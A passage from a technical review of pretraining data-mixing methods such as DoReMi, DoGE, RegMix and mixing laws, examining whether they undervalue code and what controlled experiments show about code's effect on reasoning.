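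new Lᵢ = old Lᵢ − b Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the weight of domain j, b is a scaling factor, and Aᵢⱼ is how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. A developer who wants the lowest total loss should judge domain j by the sum of Aᵢⱼ over every i, which is its total benefit to all domains, including itself. The corresponding update multiplies the weight of j by the exponential of a step size times that sum.

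Chen and colleagues prove that training DoReMi's proxy is equivalent to this update with a particular matrix A. Each diagonal entry Aⱼⱼ is domain j's own excess loss, clipped at zero, and every other entry is zero. Their result implies that DoReMi's procedure would be the right way to minimise average loss if no domain affected another, though they don't claim it was designed for that purpose.

Suppose that training on code lowers the loss on web text. Code's sum doesn't include that benefit, which affects the weights only indirectly. The excess loss on web text falls, so web text loses some weight, and all the other domains share that weight in proportion to what they already have. Books gain at the same rate as code, even though they did nothing to lower the loss on web text. The reference model has usually trained on some code too, so its own loss on web text is also somewhat lower, which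 makes the effect on excess loss even smaller.

Benefits that appear only outside the corpus cannot affect the mixture weights. Suppose every domain's loss follows the same path in two cases, but in one of them code also doubles the model's score on logic puzzles that appear in no domain. DoReMi would return the same weights in both.

This shows that the method ignores transfer, but it doesn't show that code loses by it. Chen and colleagues measured the matrix directly for GitHub and C4. They trained a model with 160 million parameters for 2,000 steps, continued for 100 steps on each of nine mixtures, and fitted A to the changes in loss. From a starting mixture with 60% GitHub, they found:

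| | Training on GitHub | Training on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss on GitHub | 0.119 | 0.027 |
| Reduction in loss on C4 | −0.010 | 0.104 |
| Total | 0.109 | 0.131 |
| Total if the fit allows no transfer | 0.135 | 0.098 |

Web text helped the model predict code, while code made it slightly worse at predicting web text. Ignoring this transfer puts GitHub ahead of C4, and counting it reverses the order, so in this case the omission favours code. Counting transfer also gave StackExchange priority over ArXiv, by 0.282 to 0.274. These are small effects in a small model, and they concern only the prediction of text from the listed domains.

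### DoGE: scoring a domain by what it does for a target

Fan and colleagues' method, DoGE (Domain Reweighting with Generalization Estimation), fills in the entries that DoReMi sets to zero. It starts from a single training step. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on domain j, the direction in parameter space that raises that loss fastest. Training on a mixture with weights αⱼ moves the parameters by −η Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on a target i then changes by −η Σⱼ αⱼ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries, is positive when a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other.

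Adding over all the targets gives each domain a score:

Wⱼ = ⟨gⱼ, Σ gᵢ⟩, with the sum over the targets i

After each step, DoGE multiplies each domain's weight by exp(ηWⱼ/μ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A larger μ makes the changes smaller. Like DoReMi, DoGE averages the weights over the proxy's run to get the final weights, but it needs no reference model.

When the targets are the training domains, Wⱼ includes the inner product of gⱼ with itself. A domain can therefore gain weight because it helps the others or because its own gradient is large, which usually means the model still has much to learn there.

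The score depends on the list of targets. In an invented model with two parameters, the gradients might be (3, 1) for web text, (1, 2) for code and (0, 3) for a set of reasoning problems. If the targets are web text and code, their gradients add up to (4, 3), so web text scores 15 and code scores 10. If the target is the reasoning problems, web text scores 3 and code scores 6, so the order is reversed even though the data and the model are the same.

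Fan and colleagues saw something similar on SlimPajama. They used an 82-million-parameter proxy model to compute domain weights, first with all seven domains as targets and then with each domain as the only target. When a domain was the only target, they removed it from the training data.

| Target | GitHub's weight | StackExchange's weight | Combined weight of C4 and Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
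| All seven domains | 0.070 | 0.166 | 0.483 |
| StackExchange | 0.637 | removed | 0.175 |
| ArXiv | 0.161 | 0.366 | 0.267 |
| Wikipedia | 0.103 | 0.204 | 0.452 |
| Books | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.686 |
| Common Crawl | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.674 (C4 only) |
| C4 | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.721 (Common Crawl only) |

Code's weight ranges from 3% to 64%, depending on the target domain. It is high for StackExchange, where many posts are about programming, and close to an equal share (one sixth) for scientific papers. For web text, code gets almost nothing, and this worked well for predicting web text. With C4 as the target, a 124-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 64 on C4 without training on it, compared with 90 for equal weights on the other six domains and 71 for equal weights on all seven, including C4.

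Part of web text's large share in the top row comes from how the dataset divides its domains. Two of the seven targets, C4 and Common Crawl, are web text, and each is credited for improving the other. A developer who merged them would have one web target out of six. Whether 48% counts as favouring web text also depends on the baseline. Equal weights would give web text only 29%, but Common Crawl alone makes up 72.6% of RedPajama, the larger collection from which SlimPajama derives. Compared with RedPajama, DoGE reduces the weight on web text and gives StackExchange ten times its 1.7% share.

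With the all-domain weights, a 684-million-parameter model had an average perplexity of 15.8, compared with 16.5 for uniform sampling. Perplexity improved in five domains but got slightly worse on GitHub (4.1 against 3.9) and ArXiv. Average accuracy on six tasks, none of which involves code or mathematics, rose from 50.6% to 52.3%. Most of the gain came from two question sets, COPA (on the causes and effects of events) and SciQ (on science).

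Fan and colleagues suggest that GitHub's weight stayed low because code has a limited vocabulary and little "semantic knowledge". That is a guess, and the score's limits could also explain the low weight. The score estimates the benefit of the next training step, so it would barely reflect a skill whose benefit appears only after thousands of steps. It also depends on which parameters enter the inner product. When the team used only ten of the proxy's 76 blocks of parameters, one choice of blocks gave GitHub a weight of 0.11 and web text a combined weight of 0.21, while another gave them 0.04 and 0.67.

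### Accuracy against uniform sampling

DoGE's matrix is more complete than DoReMi's, but that doesn't guarantee better mixtures. Chen and colleagues compared both methods with uniform sampling on six selections of SlimPajama domains, using models with 160 million parameters. They also tested their own method, Aioli, and Skill-It, which first trains a model on each domain alone to measure how much this training lowers the loss on the others. The table shows the change in average perplexity relative to uniform sampling, so negative numbers are improvements.

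| Domains | DoReMi | DoGE | Skill-It | Aioli | GitHub's weight in DoReMi | GitHub's weight in DoGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.33 | −0.21 | | |
| Books, StackExchange | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.73 | −0.44 | | |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.57 | −0.23 | | |
| GitHub, C4 | +5.30 | +0.18 | +0.55 | −0.34 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
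| All seven | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

DoReMi's objective doesn't always favour web text. DoReMi lost to uniform sampling whenever the selected domains included GitHub, and beat it otherwise. In the cases with GitHub, it gave code far more weight than was best for average perplexity. For a mixture of GitHub and C4, a direct search found that the best share of GitHub was about 0.3. But when Fan and colleagues ran DoReMi on the same seven domains, it gave GitHub a weight of 0.07.

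One plausible reason is that DoReMi moves weight towards code early in the run, when code has the higher excess loss. An untrained proxy has a loss of about 10.8 on every domain, the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. Going by the perplexities above, a trained reference model's loss is roughly 1.4 on GitHub and 3.9 on C4, so the excess loss starts at about 9.4 for code and 6.9 for web text. The final weights are averages, so they depend on how long this early phase lasts. Chen and colleagues used a step size a hundred times smaller than the original, which would make the phase last longer.

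DoGE did worse than uniform sampling on five of the six selections, and on both selections that the team repeated with 1.4-billion-parameter models. This conflicts with the gains in the original DoGE experiments. Each group was testing its own method against rivals, with different batch sizes and settings, so neither result is decisive. The results also depend on the measure. In an average of perplexities, an improvement from 60 to 57 on web text counts as much as one from 6 to 3 on code, even though the improvement on code is a far bigger change in loss.

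According to Chen and colleagues, the equation is sound, but the methods fill in the matrix with the wrong values. The equation explained about 95% of the variation in the losses they measured. How closely a method's values matched the measured ones accounted for about half of the variation in its results. Aioli estimates the matrix during the main run. It spends a small part of each round on mixtures that lean towards one domain at a time, records how every loss changes, and solves for the matrix. It beat uniform sampling on all six selections, by 0.27 points on average, with no extra training runs. A version that ignored transfer gained 0.23, so leaving out the transfer entries made little difference within these domains. On the full dataset, Aioli's weights, averaged over the run, were all about 0.14, almost the same as uniform sampling.

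Updates that optimise only the next stage of training can also favour code. When training started from equal weights on GitHub and C4, the measured matrix ranked GitHub higher after 2,000 steps and C4 marginally higher after 4,000. The 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues describes dynamic methods, which update the mixture in stages to keep up with such changes. But when *Aioli* split a run into two halves and tried 81 combinations of mixtures, the best final result came from 30% GitHub in the first half and 60% in the second. Its average perplexity was 34.7. Choosing the best mixture for the first half on its own led to 60% GitHub followed by 40%, and a perplexity of 36.5. The experiment used a single random seed.

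The mixture that solves this optimisation problem may still not be the best one for tasks. Among the models trained on all seven domains, those with lower perplexity tended to score lower on eight question-answering and common-sense benchmarks (the correlation between perplexity and average score was 0.53). DoReMi's code-heavy mixture scored 32.4%, compared with 30.5% for uniform sampling. However, most of that gap comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which both models scored close to or below 50%, so the gap is very weak evidence in favour of code.

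### Does a worst-case objective protect code?

The best defence of DoReMi is that it protects every domain on its list. If the model falls behind on code, the excess loss on code rises, and DoReMi gives code more weight. This can change the mixture a lot, as in the runs that gave GitHub nearly half of it. Xie's team also reported a lower loss on GitHub after cutting its share, so a developer might reasonably conclude that the model had enough code.

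If the largest excess loss at the end of proxy training is ε, then the proxy's loss on code is at most ε above the reference model's. This protection depends on the reference mixture, because if the reference model saw little code, the proxy only has to match a model that saw little code. The bound also applies only to the proxy, and the main model uses only the averaged domain weights. Nor does ε need to be small. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, proxies with 510 million parameters or more did worse than an ordinary model on all 22 domains. The main models did better than their proxies, but in Fan and colleagues' longer DoReMi run, the resulting model did worse on GitHub than one trained with uniform weights.

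Even if the protection worked perfectly, it would cover only the prediction of code, while the criticism of these methods concerns the reasoning a model gains through code. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so a lower average loss may not reflect better reasoning. Suppose 95% of tokens have a loss of 0.5, and the remaining 5%, which depend on following what the program does, have a loss of 4. The average is 0.675. Cutting the loss on the hard tokens from 4 to 3 lowers the average by 0.05, but so does cutting the loss on the easy tokens from 0.5 to about 0.45. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a model that has become better at punctuation and indentation from one that has become better at tracking a computation. If only the second kind of progress carries over to reasoning, the loss on code can be low while the benefit to reasoning is small.

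If reasoning improves whenever the loss on code falls, then it's enough to keep that loss low, whether by training on code or on web text. We can't tell from the theory whether reasoning does improve in this way. Nor can we conclude that DoReMi gives code too little weight, because it ignores any harm code does to reasoning as well as the benefits.

The obvious remedy, adding a domain of reasoning problems to the corpus, would work differently in DoReMi and DoGE. If the model lagged on the new domain, DoReMi would give it more reasoning problems but would not raise code's weight in response, however much code helped. DoGE would raise code's weight to the extent that code's gradient agreed with the gradient of the reasoning problems. DoGE can also use those problems only as a target, without training on them, which DoReMi does not allow. Fan and colleagues tried only SlimPajama's own domains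 and two languages, Catalan and Dutch, as targets.

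## Experiments with many small models: predicting the best mixture from a chosen target

DoGE estimates a domain's benefit one training step at a time. A more direct approach is to train many small models on different mixtures, measure the target on each, and fit a formula that predicts the target for untried mixtures. If code improves the target by the end of a small run, the formula can capture that, even when the benefit comes through another domain. The predicted best mixture still depends on the choice of target, and on whether large models respond to a mixture as small ones do.

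### How RegMix works

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, treat the choice of mixture as a regression problem:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures and train a proxy model with 1 million parameters on each, for 1 billion tokens. Such a set of proxies is called a swarm.
2. Measure the target metric, such as the loss on one domain, for every proxy.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the metric from the domain weights.
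4. Score a very large number of new mixtures with the regression, and average the 100 with the best predictions.
5. Train the main model on that average.

Liu and colleagues drew the random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. They based it on the domains' natural sizes and varied its spread, so some mixtures consist almost entirely of one or two domains and others are more even. The proxies have only two layers, and their count of 1 million parameters excludes the embeddings, the roughly 13 million numbers that represent the vocabulary.

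The team tried two kinds of regression. Linear regression predicts the metric as a constant plus a weighted sum of the domain weights. It can't represent diminishing returns, so the best predicted mixture is always a single domain. LightGBM adds up many small decision trees, and can represent a case where adding code helps only until it makes up 10% of the mixture.

Predicting the results of a million mixtures takes less than 10 seconds on one processor. Training the whole swarm of small models takes about 2% of the compute needed to train a single model with a billion parameters, and about a tenth of what the team estimates DoReMi needs.

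### Do rankings carry over to larger models?

RegMix assumes that if one mixture beats another in small models, it also does so in large ones. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. They tested it on 17 of The Pile's domains, because copyright problems had made the other five unavailable. The target was the loss on Pile-CC, the domain from Common Crawl. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results for mixtures outside the swarm. A correlation of 1 means that both put the mixtures in the same order.

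| Models tested | Number of mixtures | Linear regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M parameters, 1B tokens | 256 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 60M parameters, 1B tokens | 256 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1B parameters, 25B tokens | 64 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The predictions held up well for models a thousand times larger than the proxies. Adding proxies helped more than training them for longer, as 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion. Proxies with 60 million parameters produced mixtures similar to those from the smallest proxies, whereas DoReMi's weights changed greatly with the size of the proxy.

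These correlations come from mixtures spread widely over the possible range. A method can rank such a set almost perfectly and still misorder the few mixtures near the top, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. Liu and colleagues didn't test rank invariance above 1 billion parameters, because training 64 models with 3 billion parameters would have taken as much compute as training one such model on 3.2 trillion tokens.

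The correlations also cover only the loss on web text. A two-layer model can't solve multi-step arithmetic problems whatever mixture it is trained on, so we couldn't use a swarm of such models to find the mixture that produces the best scores on those problems.

### Web text as the target

Liu and colleagues chose the target by training 64 models with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures and comparing each model's loss on every domain with its scores on 13 benchmarks. The loss on Pile-CC had the strongest correlation with most of the benchmarks, although they had expected the loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the correlation was close to 1. They suggest that Pile-CC works well because it covers so many topics.

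The regression never uses a task score, but scores on common-sense and reading tasks determined what it minimises. The last column below shows the resulting mixture. The default column contains The Pile's hand-picked weights, and every column is rescaled to the 17 available domains. The published weights for online mixing add up to only 0.70, so the values here are divided by that total.

| Domain | Default | DoReMi | Online mixing | RegMix |
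|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 0.142 | 0.743 | 0.128 | 0.870 |
| Wikipedia | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| PubMed Central | 0.136 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| ArXiv | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| GitHub | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| StackExchange | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
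| Ubuntu IRC | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| HackerNews | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.012 |

RegMix cuts GitHub, StackExchange, ArXiv and DM Mathematics even further than DoReMi does, from a combined 33% of the default mixture to 0.1%. This is unsurprising because the target is loss on web pages, so code would get weight only if it lowered that loss more than the web text it displaced. In the *Aioli* experiments, training on GitHub made a small model slightly worse at predicting web text.

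The weights of the small domains are harder to explain. Ubuntu IRC, which consists of chat logs about a version of Linux, gets 6.4%. PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, gets no weight from the LightGBM regression, although the linear regression suggested that it helps with every other domain. Little can be concluded from any one of these weights.

Online data mixing, by Albalak and colleagues, uses no proxy models. It adjusts the weights during the main run, giving more weight to domains where the model's loss is currently high. Code usually has a low loss, so this rule doesn't favour it either, but the method spreads the weight far more evenly than DoReMi or RegMix. Liu and colleagues used only its final weights and kept them fixed, so their comparison doesn't test whether adjusting the mixture during training helps.

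The DoReMi column needs similar caution because Xie's team computed those weights with a different tokeniser. Jiang and colleagues list weights recomputed for the tokeniser that Liu and colleagues used, which give Pile-CC only 14% and GitHub 3.3%. GitHub's natural share in that list is 12.3%, so DoReMi still cuts code sharply, but it no longer puts most of the weight on one web domain.

### Web text alone does as well as DoReMi

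Liu and colleagues then trained billion-parameter models on these mixtures and on Pile-CC alone. The table shows results for four of the 14 tasks and the average of all 14.

| | Default | Online mixing | DoReMi | Pile-CC alone | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 37.4 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 |
| LAMBADA | 29.8 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| COPA | 66.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
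| LogiQA | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| Average score (%) | 45.1 | 45.0 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 47.3 |

A model trained only on web pages matched DoReMi and came within half a point of RegMix. One task, COPA, accounts for about two thirds of that gap. On a second suite of nine tasks, with five runs for each mixture, the averages were 39.5 for the default weights, 41.1 for DoReMi, 41.2 for web text alone and 41.5 for RegMix, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. Most of the improvement over the default weights therefore comes from using much more web text, which a developer could do without any optimisation.

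The tie also means these tasks don't require a code domain. They test common sense, reading, word prediction and school science, and none involves programming or mathematics. The one logic test, LogiQA, doesn't distinguish the models, since they all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues say that models of this size, trained on this data, score almost at random on MMLU and close to zero on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Even if leaving out code had damaged the models' reasoning, this evaluation would have been very unlikely to show it.

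The result also does not show that code is harmful. One of the 64 test models was trained on a mixture with 38% Pile-CC, 18% StackExchange and 9.5% GitHub. It averaged 47.6% on the original 13 tasks, only 0.3 points below the best test model. The default mixture, which had much less web text and barely half as much GitHub code, averaged 46.5% on the same tasks. One mixture is weak evidence, but it suggests that the default mixture did badly because it contained too little web text, not because it contained code.

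### Which losses predict which abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, provide evidence on whether web loss would still be the best target if the tasks included programming and mathematics. They measured the loss of 31 public models, in bits per character (a close relative of bits-per-byte), on three collections of text: Common Crawl pages, Python code from GitHub, and mathematics papers from arXiv. They used recent text so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They then compared these losses with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

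The correlations below are negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score. The last column gives the typical error, in percentage points, of predicting a model's score from its loss with a straight line.

| Ability tested | Text used to measure loss | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Knowledge and common sense | Python code | −0.826 | 3.0 |
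| Programming | Python code | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics | Web pages | −0.623 | 8.9 |
| GSM8K, solved by writing programs | Python code | −0.731 | 13.9 |
| GSM8K, solved by writing programs | Mathematics papers | −0.787 | 12.5 |
| GSM8K, solved by writing programs | Both combined | −0.929 | 7.5 |

Loss on mathematics papers predicts mathematical ability much better than loss on web pages does. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in maths scores (the squared correlation), compared with 39% for web loss. The choice of text also matters for general knowledge, where the correlation with MMLU scores strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when Huang and colleagues measured loss on textbooks instead of web pages.

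The last three rows are the most relevant to code. In those tests, the model writes a short program to compute the answer to each maths problem. Code and mathematics together predict success well, but neither does alone. Web loss alone would be the wrong target for a developer who wanted this ability.

However, this study doesn't establish that code improves reasoning. Its only mismatched pairs were web loss with mathematics and code loss with general knowledge, so it didn't test how well code loss predicts performance on mathematics done without programs. Its models also range from 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters, whereas a developer choosing a mixture holds the model's size fixed. Larger models tend to be better at everything, which strengthens all of the correlations. The main mathematics result excludes three Qwen models, which had probably seen some of the benchmark problems in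 training.

In later work on code, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Luo, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) also link compression to programming ability, but they report that ability follows the logarithm of bits per character, not a straight line. They argue that earlier studies found a straight line because those studies covered only one end of the curve. Equal reductions in code loss therefore don't bring equal gains in ability, but averaging loss over domains treats them as if they did.

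### Data mixing laws

LightGBM can fit almost any pattern but needs hundreds of proxies. Other researchers assume a simple formula and fit it with far fewer. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with models of 70 million and 160 million parameters trained on GitHub and Pile-CC in five proportions. After they subtracted a constant, the logarithm of each domain's loss fell in a straight line as its share grew. For several domains, they propose

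Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on domain i and rⱼ is the weight of training domain j. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ, which is normally positive, scales the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ is negative if training on domain j helps the model predict domain i, and positive if it hurts.

They fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of GitHub, Books3 and Pile-CC (web text), then predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on GitHub, where losses ranged from about 1 to 3, and less than 0.01 on Books3 and Pile-CC. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88 on GitHub, 0.13 on Books3 and 0.10 on Pile-CC.

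An invented example with two domains shows how the formula leads to a mixture. Suppose the loss on code is 1 + 2 exp(−5r) and the loss on web text is 2.9 + 0.4 exp(−2(1 − r)), where r is the share of code. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 cuts the loss on code from 3.00 to 2.21, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts it only from 1.27 to 1.16. The best share of code depends on how much each loss counts in the target:

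| Target | Best share of code |
|---|---|
| Web loss only | 0% |
| 95% web loss, 5% code loss | 23% |
| Equal average of the two | 65% |

The zero in the top row follows from the form of the formula. The exponential always rises with the sum inside it, so the loss on one domain is lowest when all the weight is on the training domain with the lowest coefficient. For web loss, that will almost certainly be web text. Under this formula, code can appear in the best mixture for a single target only if it is the most useful domain for that target, and then it would be the whole mixture. A balanced mixture requires a target that combines several losses.

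Ye and colleagues grouped The Pile into five broad domains and found little interaction between most pairs. Dialogue helped the model predict internet text, while symbolic data (code and generated mathematics) made it worse at predicting prose. This agrees with the measurements in *Aioli*.

To choose a mixture for a large model, Ye and colleagues first used ordinary scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more training and more parameters, to extrapolate the losses from small runs on each mixture to the full size. They then fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. A billion-parameter model trained on the mixture they found for RedPajama matched one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

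That mixture seems to have favoured technical text. *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes a rival method, applied the published weights to SlimPajama. The resulting model had lower perplexity than *Chameleon*'s own model on GitHub (4.0 against 4.2) and ArXiv (7.6 against 8.3), but higher perplexity on C4 (45.8 against 42.6) and books (45.1 against 39.2). Ye and colleagues had used The Pile, much of which is technical, as their target. Predicting the best mixture from small models doesn't in itself lead to less code.

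### BiMix and the missing transfer terms

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, use a formula with even fewer coefficients:

Lᵢ = (Aᵢ / rᵢ^αᵢ) × (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

Here rᵢ is domain i's own weight, s is the number of training steps, and the other symbols are constants to fit. If α is 0.1, for example, doubling a domain's weight lowers its loss by about 7%, however long the training. Ge and colleagues predicted the losses at 200,000 steps from earlier checkpoints with an average error below 0.2%. They also fitted the formula to four mixtures of The Pile and used it to predict losses on two others, where it explained 97% of the variation on average but only 79% for the worst domain.

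The formula has no terms for transfer between domains, so code can gain weight only by lowering the loss on code, as in DoReMi's update. The formula also predicts an infinite loss for any domain with zero weight, so code always gets some weight if code loss is part of the average. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws because of this infinite loss, since a model that has never trained on a domain still predicts its text to some extent.

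Liu and colleagues object to the formula for a different reason. They plotted each domain's loss against its own weight for all 512 proxies, and only a few domains, such as DM Mathematics, came close to the straight line that a power law gives on logarithmic axes. For most, including Pile-CC, the loss also depended on the rest of the mixture. Ge and colleagues saw straighter lines, but they had only six mixtures, so the effects of other domains were less likely to show.

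The choice of formula can make little difference in practice. Ge and colleagues found that a billion-parameter model trained on their optimised mixture had about the same accuracy as one trained on RegMix's, on two sets of factual questions and LAMBADA. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an extended linear regression, and reports lower test perplexity than RegMix, BiMix and the exponential law in all four of its settings. Its usual target gives every domain's loss the same weight, so code counts as much as web text. The choice of target can affect the share of code far more than the choice of formula.

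### How the best mixture changes with scale

*AutoScale* challenges rank invariance directly. It models the total validation loss as a sum of power laws, one for each domain's token count. Fitting them takes a baseline run and two more runs per domain, one with triple the domain's data and one with a third of it, so seven domains require 15 runs. The researchers found one mixture for a budget of 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion, then trained a 774-million-parameter model on each mixture at both budgets. The table gives the average perplexity.

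| Weights | Trained on 0.3B tokens | Trained on 1.2B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, chosen at 0.3B | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| *AutoScale*, chosen at 0.3B | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| *AutoScale*, chosen at 1.2B | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each of the two *AutoScale* mixtures won at its own budget, but by only 0.18 and 0.12. More strikingly, RegMix's advantage over uniform weights fell from 1.48 to 0.25. This is consistent with the high correlations Liu and colleagues measured, because mixtures close to the best can change places without much effect on the ranking of a widely scattered set.

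The proposed explanation is that domains become exhausted at different rates. If domain i contributes βᵢNᵢ^(−γᵢ) to the loss, where Nᵢ is its number of tokens, a domain with a small γ stays useful for longer. The best number of tokens for each domain then grows by its own constant factor from one budget to the next. Suppose the best allocation is 100 million tokens each of Wikipedia and web text at a small budget, and 200 million and 400 million at a larger one. At the next budget, Wikipedia doubles again to 400 million and web text quadruples again to 1.6 billion. Wikipedia's share falls from 50% to 33% and then 20%, even though its number of tokens keeps rising.

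In the experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers dominated the best mixtures at small budgets, while C4 and Common Crawl gained as the budget grew. The trend beyond 1.2 billion tokens is a projection, and the researchers say that it doesn't guarantee the best result at each scale. They did test a projected mixture with 3 billion tokens:

| Perplexity | *AutoScale* | RegMix | Data mixing laws | Uniform, 30% more tokens |
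|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| ArXiv | 16.6 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Books | 29.2 | 33.0 | 34.5 | 31.1 |
| C4 | 34.2 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 40.3 |
| Average of all seven domains | 21.1 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| Average log-perplexity | 2.95 | 2.93 | 2.98 | 2.92 |

*AutoScale* has the best average perplexity but the worst result on GitHub of all the mixtures tested. The last row, calculated from the published figures for each domain, averages the log-perplexities instead, which puts RegMix slightly ahead. An average of perplexities gives little weight to the 29% increase in perplexity on code, so the apparent case for using less code depends partly on the choice of average.

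The 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues argues that code and mathematics help most at small budgets. *AutoScale* supports this only indirectly, since its text names Wikipedia and scientific papers as the most helpful sources early on and doesn't mention code. The measurements in *Aioli*, where C4 overtook GitHub during training, are more direct evidence, but they cover only one small model and two domains. The claim is plausible for next-token loss, but there is little evidence that it holds for code.

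Model size matters as well as the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) compares an additive formula, in which mixture and model size affect the loss separately, with a joint formula in which they interact. Under the additive formula, the best mixture is the same at every size. In one set of experiments, the joint formula reduced the error in predicting GitHub loss from 1.10% to 0.38% for models with 700 million parameters, but only from 1.69% to 1.46% for models with 1 billion. The effect of the mixture on code loss therefore seems to change with model size, though not dramatically over this range.

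*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) makes the stronger claim that earlier mixture laws extrapolate poorly to large models. Its law lets the effect of the mixture vary with model size, and a second formula predicts benchmark accuracy from loss. The resulting mixtures gave higher benchmark accuracy than the baselines in models with up to 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active per token). Another remedy is to keep adjusting the mixture weights during the main run, as the Aioli method does. When Chen and colleagues used Aioli to adjust weights learned in shorter runs, test perplexity fell by up to 12 points compared with existing methods.

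The survey's argument implies that short proxy runs may give code too much weight, but small proxies may also give it too little. If code mainly helps reasoning that appears only in larger models, training many tiny models won't reveal that benefit, and neither will fitting a better formula to the same losses.

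## Controlled training runs that vary the share of code

The most direct way to find out whether code improves reasoning is to train similar models on different amounts of code and test them on tasks other than programming. Most models in these experiments have between 240 million and 4 billion parameters, far more than RegMix's proxies. They can handle reading comprehension and simple inference but are still poor at mathematics.

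### Replacing text or adding to it

With a fixed token budget, more code means less text, so if a model gets worse at a task, the cause could be either the added code or the missing text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore trained models in two settings. The competitive setting fixes the total number of tokens and replaces text with code. The additive setting fixes the amount of text and adds code to it, so a model with N text tokens and a code share of m trains on N/(1 − m) tokens in total.

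Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on text from C4 and code from The Pile's GitHub domain. The competitive models replace some of the text with code, keeping the total at 132 billion tokens, while the additive models add code to 132 billion tokens of text. At a code share of 50%, the competitive model trains on 66 billion tokens each of text and code, and the additive model trains on 132 billion of each. Because the additive model gets twice as much training, the team also trained text-only models on the larger totals. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

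Mixing methods such as DoReMi operate in the competitive setting, because their weights sum to 1. The additive setting is closer to the situation of a developer who has run out of good text but has the budget for more training.

### An early comparison with too many differences

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 GB of text and 50 GB of Python code. They compared it with two existing Chinese language models from the PanGu series, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, which were trained only on text from similar sources. The table shows accuracy on four tests of general reasoning and one about code.

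| Test | Text, 2.6B | Text, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (exam questions) | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| JEC-QA (legal exam questions) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| E-KAR (analogies) | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| CosQA (matching code to questions) | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

The model trained with code beat the text model of the same size on every test, and beat the 13-billion-parameter text model, which is five times larger, on all but logic. Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning. But only the gain on analogies is sizeable. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests the test had 22 questions, so the gain there is probably one question. The larger text model also did no better than the smaller one on legal and science questions, so these tests may not be very sensitive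 to ability.

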